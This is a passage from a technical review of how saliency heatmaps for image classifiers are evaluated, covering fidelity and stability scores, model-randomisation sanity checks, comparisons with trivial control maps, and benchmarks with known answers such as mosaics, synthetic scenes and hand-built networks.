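ViT-Tiny's lower deletion score is weak evidence that its maps are more faithful, because it comes from a different network and the advantage disappears with blur fill. The comparison with RISE on the same DenseNet121 is more convincing. Removing pixels in RISE's order gave a deletion score of 0.130, so the network responded strongly to certain pixels, and Grad-CAM ranked them too low. RISE has an advantage because it hides pixels by setting them to zero, as the deletion test does, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

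### Making the network itself smoother

Instead of smoothing the heatmap, developers can train a network whose gradient changes less from image to image. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, Yeh and colleagues show that a gradient map satisfies

max-sensitivity ≤ L × r and infidelity ≤ (L²/2) × E[‖I‖⁴]

where r is the test radius and I the change to the image. Lowering L tightens both limits. This fits Tan and Tian's finding that a robust model provides robust explanations "for free".

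Adversarial training can make heatmaps both more stable and more faithful. At each step, the developer searches for the small image change that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with an adversarially trained one. For heatmaps that multiply gradients by pixel values, max-sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36.

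These drops probably overstate the improvement. The maps in this comparison apparently were not rescaled, since 2.32 exceeds the maximum of 2 for rescaled maps. If the second network's score reacts less to every change, both numbers shrink even if its maps are proportionally no better.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training with feature-map smoothing, which blurs the network's internal grids of activity. They inserted the blur after the first block of layers and kept a direct connection around it so fine detail could still pass. For each data set, they compared three versions of each network on 1,000 test images that all three classified correctly.

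The table shows their results for plain gradient maps. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal importance and near 1 if a few pixels have almost all the importance. Output instability is the relative output stability measure described earlier, where lower is better. Fidelity is an AOPC computed with ROAD's fill, where higher is better.

| Data set and training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output instability | Fidelity |
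|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial and smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial and smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
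| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial and smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and, by structural similarity, more stable under noise. Smoothing improved the similarity further. But adversarial training also increased output instability, and smoothing only partly reversed the increase. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the maps can fluctuate even when the logits hardly change. The increase may also come from the measure itself, which divides by the change in the logits, so steadier logits alone would raise the instability score.

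Fidelity mostly stayed level or improved, but for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST it fell from 0.32 to 0.31 with adversarial training and to 0.28 with smoothing. The improvements are uncertain because each row describes a different network, and because Song and colleagues found that ROAD tends to give higher scores to smoother maps.

Retraining lowers accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points on Imagenette. It also replaces the network, so the new maps can't explain the old network's decisions. In a study with 65 graduate students, the average rating for trust in the classification rose from 2.02 out of 5 with maps from the ordinary networks to 3.14 with maps from the smoothed ones. The students saw images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the smoothed networks were about ten percentage points less accurate.

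### Reading the two numbers together

Making a heatmap more stable should also make it more faithful when the map varies more than the network's response to the changes of interest, but should make it less faithful when the response itself varies. A tester can tell these cases apart by measuring infidelity twice on an altered copy of the image, once with the copy's own map and once with the original image's map.

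Consider the function max(a, b), with (0.50, 0.49) as the original image and (0.49, 0.50) as the copy. The gradient map jumps from (1, 0) for the original to (0, 1) for the copy. If the tester darkens the copy's pixels one at a time by 0.005, the jump is justified, because the copy's own map predicts every drop in the output exactly and the original's map does not. If the tester darkens them one at a time by 0.2, the jump hardly helps, because the copy's own map has an infidelity of 0.018 and the original's map 0.020. The smoother map (½, ½) does better, with an infidelity of 0.009.

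Stability and fidelity scores are comparable only if they come from the same network and concern the changes the user cares about. If stability is high but fidelity is poor, the tester should compare heatmaps of different images, because a hot spot that stays in the same place suggests that the map is nearly constant. If fidelity is good but stability is poor, smoothing the heatmap may remove detail that reflects the network's real behavior.

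## Does the heatmap depend on what the model learned?

An edge detector draws the outlines in a photo without using a classifier. On a photo of a bird, the result looks much like a heatmap, because the bird's outline is where a person expects the evidence to be. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular attribution methods do more than detect edges. They destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its heatmaps changed.

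### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, from the output layer down to the input. After each step, a new heatmap of the same photo was compared with the original. A variant of the test randomised a single layer and left the rest intact. The main network was an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, which was randomised in 17 steps.

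The second test used a new network, trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. This network memorised its training set, with over 95% accuracy, but did no better than chance on new images. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a heatmap of a CT scan stays the same when the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

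| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × pixel values | signs change, visible shape remains | signs change, visible shape remains |
| Guided Backprop | map stays the same | map changes but still covers most of the object |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps. In one example, a network had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided Backprop produced almost the same map for this network as for one with entirely random weights, so a doctor could not tell from the map whether the network had learned anything.

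The results for Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM depend on how the maps are compared. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The absolute values changed much less, and the shape of a bird remained visible after several randomisation steps. Measured by structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for the randomised Inception network stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backprop. This may be because Grad-CAM maps often have large empty areas, which raise structural similarity.

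### Why an untrained network can draw a bird

A heatmap can show edges even if the network has learned nothing. Suppose a filter slides along a row of pixels and, for each neighboring pair, subtracts the left pixel's brightness from twice the right pixel's. The network sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The row has a brightness of 1 on its left side and 0.2 on its right side.

Where the brightness is constant, the filter's result is positive. Each pixel there counts once with weight −1 and once with weight 2, so its gradient is 1. At the boundary, the result is −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, which becomes zero. The two pixels next to the boundary each lose one of their weights, leaving gradients of 2 and −1. The gradient map is therefore flat except at the edge, even though the weights are arbitrary. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for a 3 × 3 filter and suggest that something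 similar happens in deeper networks.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values can also reproduce the image because a pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the gradient is. Suppose four pixels of a handwritten digit have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.0, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.4). The products are (0, 0, 0.72, −0.40). With a random gradient of (−0.6, 0.7, −0.5, 0.9), they are (0, 0, −0.45, 0.90). The two nonzero products change sign, but both maps colour the same pixels, and a map of absolute values hides the sign change.

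### Noisy maps do well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the weight test and removal tests rank attribution methods differently. In a removal test on three networks, they blurred the 30 highest-ranked squares in each of 1,000 ImageNet photos. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients, gradients multiplied by pixel values, and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backprop does worse than these three in the weight test.

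This doesn't prove that Guided Backprop is faithful. Blurring removes edges and texture, so a plain edge map might also have done well, and the comparison did not include one.

Binder and colleagues' first explanation for the disagreement is that the weight test favours noisy maps. A method scores well when its old and new maps have low similarity, and two maps of random noise have almost none. Binder and colleagues prove that this problem affects structural similarity, rank correlation and squared distance. For example, suppose a method's maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.5. Adding independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map itself, would lower the correlation to 0.25. The method would seem to depend more on the model, although its maps had only become noisier. This may be partly why gradient maps, which are often grainy, score so well.

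The test's result also depends on the similarity measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a transformer and found that randomising the classification layer lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the Pearson correlation.

### What random upper layers leave intact

Their second explanation is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomised everything above. The LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and the face and hat of a person, and still left the lake blank.

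Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives n_L large activations and n_S small ones, and every large activation is at least K times as big as every small one. If the large activations make a positive combined contribution, the chance that the small ones contribute more is at most

½ − (1/π) × arctan(K × √(n_L / n_S))

With K = 10 and equal numbers of small and large activations, this is about 3%. With 100 small activations for every large one, it rises to 25%. Regions that strongly activate the trained layers will therefore usually remain prominent in the heatmap.

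Some networks hardly change when one layer is randomised. In a ResNet, skip connections carry signals past each block of layers unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated with the old ones, and the LRP map barely changed. A faithful map should change little in this case, but the randomisation test counts that as a failure.

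They recommend using the test only to find out whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also propose ignoring pixels to which the lower layers don't respond, and leaving out the part of the map that passes through skip connections. Both changes would have to be adapted to each architecture.

Randomising layers from the input upwards may be more informative, because it destroys the strong signals first. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which introduced a method for explaining the similarity a network assigns to two inputs, tried both directions. In both, its maps lost their structure after the first randomised layer.

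Given these objections, a map that changes only a little when some layers are random is not necessarily flawed. The objections are much weaker for Guided Backprop in the X-ray example, where no trained layer remained.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a map can also stay the same because the task is too simple. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so trained and untrained networks may both respond mainly to it. A map that marks the digit would then be right for both.

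They therefore average the change in the map over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [ φ(x; Mₜ) − φ(x; M′) ] × P(t | x)

Here φ is the heatmap, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x belongs to task t. The original test covers only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks in which a trained network must ignore part of what an untrained network responds to.

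For example, one experiment used pairs of small photos placed side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of them, here the espresso, determined the label. A ResNet18 was fine-tuned on such pairs until it was about 77% accurate. Its gradient and Guided Backprop maps marked only the espresso, while the maps of an untrained network marked both photos. In another task, the network had to recognise either a digit or a shape added to the picture, and both methods marked whichever object it had to recognise.

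This shows that Guided Backprop can depend on what a network has learned. But the evidence consists of example images, and it doesn't make the method safe to use on ordinary tasks. Someone inspecting the bone-age network would still get a map that looks the same as one from an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that their version of the test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between existing methods.

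### Revised weight tests

Hedström and colleagues proposed two revisions in 2024. One averages the results over noisy copies of the image, as Dembinsky and colleagues describe, which should reduce the effect of random noise in the maps. The other, the efficient model parameter randomisation test, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* gives its formula:

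Ψ = ( ξ(map of the random network) − ξ(map of the trained network) ) / ξ(map of the trained network)

ξ is the complexity of a map, for which entropy is a common measure. Entropy is low if a few patches hold most of the importance and high if it is spread evenly. Suppose the trained network's map is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with an entropy of 1.36 bits, and the random network's map is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), with an entropy of 2 bits. Then Ψ = 0.47. According to *REPEAT* (2024), a high positive value is good, because a random network's maps should be more disordered. The remote-sensing study that gives the formula instead treats lower values as better, which seems to be a mistake.

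This version needs only one fully randomised network, so it avoids the problem of trained lower layers. It also gives noise no advantage, since a noisy map has high entropy before and after randomisation. But it doesn't measure where the importance lies. If the map changes from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), Ψ is 0, the same as for a map that doesn't change.

### Comparing heatmaps with trivial controls

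Another way to detect uninformative heatmaps is to compare them with trivial controls, which are maps made without using the network. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) used three controls: random noise, a blob in the centre of the image, and the image's edges. They had built detectors of AI-generated photos in product reviews and wanted to know whether a heatmap could serve as evidence for a detector's answer.

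For each map, they blurred patches in order of importance and measured the AOPC, the average drop in the detector's logit. They then subtracted the AOPC of the random map for the same photo, because blurring any patches lowers the logit more on some photos than on others. For example, if a map scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 on three photos and the random map scores 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3, the difference is 0.2 on each photo.

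They measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap. Each of its 2,000 rounds drew photos at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the average advantage. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval, and a map passed only if the whole interval lay above zero.

The bootstrap assumes independent units, but the 368 edited photos came from only 217 scenes. Kuturin and colleagues therefore prefer to resample whole scenes. In their analysis of all 368 photos, this widened the intervals for other measures by 5% to 64% but changed no rankings. The main comparison below used only a sample of the edited photos and resampled images individually, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

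### The same maps on two detectors

The comparison covers two detectors. Both use the same image encoder, left unchanged, with a small trained network on top. The first detector had learned to rely on traces of file compression and classified 96 of 100 edited photos as real. The second, trained on real and AI-generated photos with the same final compression, detected 75 of 200 edited photos.

The table shows the advantage over the random map, with the 95% interval in brackets.

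| Map | First detector, edited photos | Second detector, edited photos | Second detector, generated photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (control) | 0.03 (−0.50 to 0.55) | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
| Edges (control) | 0.22 (−0.08 to 0.61) | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |
| RISE | −0.06 (−0.47 to 0.32) | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
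| Occlusion | −0.18 (−0.57 to 0.23) | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | 0.24 (−0.04 to 0.56) | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.06 (−0.27 to 0.13) | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
| Grad-CAM | −0.17 (−0.59 to 0.13) | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |

On the first detector, no map clearly beat the random map on edited photos. On the second, twelve of the fifteen attribution methods clearly beat it on edited photos, and eight did on fully generated ones. The two control maps, centre and edge, never did.

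The first detector's output hardly varied, so there was little for a heatmap to explain. This probably also caused the wide intervals. Kuturin and colleagues divide each drop by the change in output between the original photo and a fully blurred one, so if that change is tiny, small fluctuations become large numbers.

Attention rollout uses only the encoder's attention, so it gives exactly the same map of a photo for both detectors. Its performance still depended on the detector. It showed no clear advantage on the first and came third on the second. Retraining the small network on shuffled labels would not change the map either. Rollout can therefore identify regions that affect the detector's output without reflecting anything the detector learned about AI-generated photos.

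The centre control and Grad-CAM did worse than random on generated photos. The shape of the removed area may be partly responsible, as in the earlier tests with scattered and connected holes.

The blur fill also limits the results. It favours occlusion, which also works by blurring patches. Replacing the blur with an average colour turned the disadvantage of several region-based maps into an advantage, although no interval excluded zero. This check covered only the first detector.

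Some maps were nearly or completely empty. RISE had the largest advantage on edited photos, but only 5 of its 200 maps contained any positive values. A removal test can still rank negative values, but a display that shows only positive evidence would usually be blank. The method by Chefer and colleagues returned all zeros for every photo, because the software reported attention weights that it had calculated separately from the ones the network used. An automatic check for blank maps caught the problem.

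### Controls that beat gradient methods

In a separate run on 184 images, Kuturin and colleagues measured infidelity and max-sensitivity. Lower is better for both.

| Map | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that ignore the image | about 1.1–1.2 | 0.00 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 1.22 | 0.91–1.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.14 | 0.91–1.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.31 | 0.91–1.09 |

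Max-sensitivity here is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after adding slight noise to the image. A value near 1 means the noise reordered the pixels almost completely. The controls score 0 only because they are constant maps, which can't change.

The infidelity result is harder to dismiss, since this measure is supposed to test fidelity. It may have arisen because every removal covered a fifth of the image. Suppose two removals lower the score by 1.0 and 1.2. A control with similar positive values everywhere can predict a drop of 1.1 for each, which gives an infidelity of 0.01. An Integrated Gradients map whose positive and negative values cancel out predicts no drop, which gives an infidelity of 1.22. The control predicts the average effect of removing a fifth of any photo, but it can't show which parts of this photo matter. Without the controls, a tester might have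 taken an infidelity of 1.2 as evidence for a map.

### Why passing is not enough

A heatmap that doesn't depend on the network can match what the network relies on only by coincidence, so a faithful method has to produce a different map when that changes. But a method can depend on the network and still be wrong. In the earlier four-patch example, a method could rank the patches in exactly the wrong order and still pass the weight test, because randomizing the weights would change its map. Only the comparison with a random map would reveal the error.

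A heatmap with a smaller error can pass both tests. The order B, A, C, D has a deletion score of about 0.38, better than the 0.50 of a random order, although it ranks the wrong patch first. A better score than a random map's shows only that the ranking contains some information about the network's response.

Failing to beat a random map is not conclusive either. If each of the four patches contributed 0.2 to the score, every order of removal would give the same result, and even a correct map could not beat a random one. Traces of AI generation are often spread over the whole photo, which may be one reason fewer maps passed on fully generated photos. That test also used only 60 photos, while the test on edited photos used 200.

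Kuturin and colleagues chose one of their own maps, which combines three region-based methods, to display next to the detector's answer. It beat the random map on both edited and generated photos, but they offer it only as a guide to where an edit might be, not as an explanation of the detector's decision.

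## Can images with known answers show which heatmap is right?

A heatmap would be easy to check if the tester knew which part of the image the network had used. Localisation scores compare the heatmap with a box or outline around the labelled object, on the assumption that the network used that object.

### Scoring a map against the object

The pointing game checks whether the hottest pixel lies inside the object. Intersection over union (IoU) keeps only the pixels above a threshold, then divides the area they share with the object by the area that either covers. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, added two more scores:

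mass accuracy = importance inside the object / total importance

rank accuracy = share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the object

where K is the number of pixels in the object.

Suppose an image has 100 cells and a cow covers 20 of them. A heatmap gives 0.12 to each of 5 cells on the head, 0.01 to each of 10 cells on the body, 0.03 to each of 10 cells of grass, and 0 to the rest. Its highest value is on the cow, so it passes the pointing game. With a threshold at half the highest value, only the head remains, so the IoU is 5/20 = 0.25. The values on the cow add up to 0.7 of a total of 1, so the mass accuracy is 0.7. The top 20 cells are the head, the grass and 5 cells of the body, so the rank accuracy is 10/20 = 0.5.

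A map can score well in the pointing game just by always pointing to the centre of the photo. IoU gives a low score to a map that marks only the cow's head, even if the network used only the head. Mass accuracy avoids this problem, but rank accuracy still gives a higher score to a map that ranks the rest of the cow above the grass.

All four scores also depend on the assumption that the network used the cow at all. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and that labelled an empty green hillside "herd of sheep". Localisation scores on ordinary photos therefore measure plausibility. To measure fidelity, the tester has to control or measure what the network uses.

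### Mosaics of several photos

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, joined four photos into a 2 × 2 mosaic. Two came from a target class, such as "cat", and two from other classes. They made a heatmap for the target class and computed

Focus = positive importance on the two target photos / positive importance on the whole mosaic

A map that ignores the target class gets an average Focus of 0.5, since the target photos fill half the mosaic. The whole target photo counts as correct, so a map can mark the meadow behind a cow without losing points. In a check with Grad-CAM, the average Focus was 0.94 for a VGG16 trained to tell cats from dogs and 0.49 for one with random weights.

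The table shows average results for two of the twelve combinations of network and data set tested. LIME was too slow to run on ImageNet.

| Method | Cats and dogs, VGG16 | ImageNet, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.97 | – |
| LRP | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Arias-Duart and colleagues call Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad almost random. But Focus ignores negative values, which puts noisy maps with both signs at a disadvantage. Suppose the values on the cat photos add up to +5 and −1, and those on the other photos to +4 and −4. The values on the other photos cancel out, so the net contribution comes entirely from the cat photos, but Focus is only 5/(5 + 4), or about 0.56.

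A correct map can also score low if two classes share evidence. In one mosaic, the Grad-CAM map for "peacock" marked the round scale on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers. The map's Focus was 0.49, but the map was correct if the network treated the scale as an eye-spot.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) extended Focus to negative values. Positive values on the target photos are true positives, and negative values on the other photos are true negatives, so Focus is the precision. The paper also measures specificity, the share of the importance on the other photos that is negative, which is 4/8 = 0.5 in the example above. B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to explain, had high precision but a specificity near 0, because their maps contain hardly any negative values. A low specificity isn't necessarily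 a fault, since a network may ignore a car when it computes the logit for "cat".

They also borrowed a check from psychological testing, where the true value of a trait is unknown too. Each mosaic is treated as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the raters agree:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

On ResNet50, α for precision was 0.88 on mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, 0.71 on ImageNet mosaics, and 0.25 on mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog. On VGG11, the values were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.14. So the ranking is fairly consistent when the network can tell the classes apart, at least on ResNet50.

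A second check was whether different attribution methods struggle with the same mosaics. On the cat and car mosaics, they mostly did not. The correlation between scores was below 0.6 for every pair of methods and usually near 0, so the difficulty did not come from the mosaics alone.

A consistent ranking can still be wrong, because a score biased towards coarse maps would rank them higher on every mosaic and so have a high α. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a map whose only hot pixel is in a target photo gets perfect precision. Mosaics may confuse the networks too. The ResNet50's top answer was "tabby" or "sports car" for only 44.5% of the cat and car mosaics, although some of the other answers may have been similar classes.

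### Computer-generated scenes

Synthetic images give the tester more control. In CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, a network answers questions about images of 3 to 10 coloured solids on a plain grey surface. The background contains no information, and the question determines which object matters. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the right heatmap is supposed to mark that sphere. The benchmark has 10,000 images, with about 40,000 simple questions about single objects and 100,000 complex ones.

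Complex questions, such as those that count or compare objects, have no single list of relevant objects, so each comes with several masks, from strict to lenient. Even for a simple question, a network may have to examine other objects and rule them out to find the tiny cyan sphere, and a faithful map could then mark those too. The published scores are also optimistic, because Arras and colleagues report the best-scoring variant of each attribution method. Ordinary users can't choose a variant this way because they have no known answers.

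A trained network can also solve a synthetic task in an unintended way. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful heatmap would have left out the central objects and so scored lower against the intended answer.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) deals with this by measuring what the network uses. Its 50 artificial bird species each have a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The tester can render the same bird without its beak, which leaves no hole in the image. Some of the 50,000 training images also lack parts, so an incomplete bird is not out-of-distribution. The correct importance of a part is the drop in the logit when the tester removes it. The map's score is the rank correlation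 between these drops and the importance the map assigns to each part.

Removing one part at a time again underestimates the importance of parts that can replace each other, because the 50 species use few of the 2,592 possible combinations and a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. Hesse and colleagues therefore have a separate test that accepts any set of parts sufficient to identify the species. It compares the map with whichever set fits it best, so a map can get full credit for marking parts that the network did not use. Two further tests catch some of these errors by checking whether the prediction stays the same when only the marked parts remain, and whether it changes when those parts are removed.

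The comparison covered 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Among the methods that work on any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average, although it had looked almost random on the mosaics. One likely reason is that FunnyBirds adds up the signed values within each part, so noise cancels out. The targets also differ in size. Coarse maps suit the mosaics, where the target is a quarter of the image, but Grad-CAM and RISE, which produce such maps, tended to miss the birds' small parts. All the methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them.

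### Planting a shortcut

Another approach is to give the network a shortcut and see whether the heatmap reveals it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. Every shape appeared equally often on every background in one data set, while in the other, certain shapes appeared more often on certain backgrounds, so the background helped to predict the shape.

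On a convolutional network, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values each put about 95% of the importance on the shape when the backgrounds were balanced, but only 50% to 53% when they were not. On a vision transformer, the share fell from about 70% to between 49% and 58%.

The maps clearly responded to the shortcut, which an edge detector could not have done. But it is unclear how far they should have moved, because the tester knows that a shortcut was available but not how much each network relied on it. The transformer's 70% on balanced data is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer used patches outside the shape, which would make the maps right, but the attribution methods may also work less well on transformers. Placing the same shape on different backgrounds and recording how the score changes would show how much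 the background mattered.

### Networks built by hand

The most direct way to know what a network uses is to set its weights by hand. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 17 layers that reports which colour covers the most pixels in an image. To find orange pixels, it checks the red, green and blue values separately. Each check gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the network computes

ReLU(red match + green match + blue match − 2)

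The result is 1 only if all three match. The network then counts the pixels of each colour, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally and the background doesn't matter.

They compared heatmaps with this known answer using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and set 0.5 as the pass mark. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when their reference colour was the background's dark grey but failed when it was black. This follows partly from the definition of the known answer, which also compares each pixel with the background colour. DeepSHAP, a combination of DeepLIFT and Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. LIME passed or failed depending on how it divided the image into superpixels.

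Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check the removal tests. They built a second version that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may when a tester fills in removed pixels. They then compared each test's ranking of the attribution methods with the ranking from the known answer. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts to unfamiliar colours |
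|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Out-of-distribution fills made all three tests less accurate and made the insertion ranking useless. Even without such fills, insertion was only moderately accurate. This supports the earlier suspicion that insertion scores mostly reflect how a network handles strange images, though the evidence comes from a network that only counts colours.

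XAI-Units also includes hand-built models, but for tables of numbers. Each one isolates a single behaviour, like a unit test in software. In one model, some inputs raise the logits of all classes equally and so have no effect on the probabilities. The Captum library's implementation of DeepLIFT gave these inputs a lot of importance. The error disappeared with the calculation that DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended, so the fault was in Captum's implementation.

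Even a hand-built model can have more than one right answer. Suppose one feature would add 3 to the output and a second feature cancels it, so the output is 0. XAI-Units defines the correct values as 3 and −3. The Shapley values, which average over both orders of adding the features, are 1.5 and −1.5, and they also describe the model correctly. Gradient methods give 0 and 0, which hides the fact that the features cancel. Against the benchmark's values, the mean squared error is 2.25 for the Shapley values and 9 for the gradient methods. The measured errors, 0.055 and 0.175, show a similar pattern. So part of the Shapley values' error comes from how the benchmark defines the correct answer.

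### Pixels that matter but say nothing about the class

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) show in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a good network can need pixels unrelated to the class. Benchmarks that use the object as the right answer assume that it needs only the related ones.

Suppose a network has to detect a faint mark in a photo of two pixels. The mark, if present, adds 0.2 to the first pixel. The lighting L varies from photo to photo and brightens both pixels equally:

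x₁ = 0.2y + L, x₂ = L

where y is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if not. The best score is x₁ − x₂, which equals 0.2y whatever the lighting. A photo with the mark might be (0.8, 0.6) and one without it (0.8, 0.8). The first pixel is the same in both, so the network needs the second to tell them apart. Yet the second pixel alone says nothing about the mark, because it shows only the lighting.

The second pixel is a suppressor variable, an input that improves a prediction by cancelling irrelevant variation in another input. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark of synthetic images, suggests that parts of the background that capture the general lighting could be suppressors in photos.

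The gradient map is (1, −1), so both pixels appear equally important. For the photo with the mark, Integrated Gradients with a black reference gives 0.8 and −0.6. Haufe and colleagues list LRP, LIME and SHAP among the other methods that can give importance to suppressors. Removal tests support these maps, because blacking out the second pixel in the photo without the mark raises the score from 0 to 0.8 and makes the network wrongly report a mark.

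In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to what the model is meant to predict. Pattern, one method that meets this condition here, relates the model's output to each feature separately. The score x₁ − x₂ is correlated with x₁ but unrelated to x₂, so Pattern gives importance only to the first pixel.

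One reply, which Rahnama endorses, is that fidelity concerns the model and not the data. By that standard (1, −1) is correct, because a map of (1, 0) would wrongly imply that editing the second pixel has no effect.

The two sides are partly asking about different changes. Turning up the lamp by 0.1 changes the photo with the mark from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.7), and the score stays at 0.2. Editing only the second pixel changes the score. The gradient map predicts both results correctly, but it doesn't show that the second pixel is used only to correct for lighting.

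This can mislead people. An expert who sees importance on an irrelevant background may reject a sound network. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure rises with age, a model may use age to correct for that rise. A reader could then wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease.

Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual purposes of explanations all require importance to imply a statistical relation with the target. That seems too strong, because they also mention a developer who wants to know which features a model uses in order to drop the rest. That developer needs to see the suppressors, since dropping them would worsen the predictions. The correct map depends on whether the reader wants to know what the network responds to or what is evidence for the class.

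The same choice affects benchmarks. *XAI-TRIS* places shapes made of four squares on noisy backgrounds, some of which contain suppressors, and treats the shape's location as the right answer. If a network uses the background to cancel noise in the shape, a faithful heatmap highlights the background too and so scores lower.

### Do the results carry over to natural photos?

Zhang and colleagues point out that a failure on one hand-built network disproves the claim that an attribution method is faithful for every network of that kind. A pass shows little about other networks, and a method that fails on hand-built networks doesn't always fail as badly on trained ones. In the test with cancelling features, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built models and only 0.060 on trained ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons,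 so the gradient is less likely to vanish.

Realism may matter less than one might expect. When Hesse and colleagues tried FunnyBirds with real background photos and textured parts, the results hardly changed. The birds were still artificial, though, and the researchers recommend using natural images as well.

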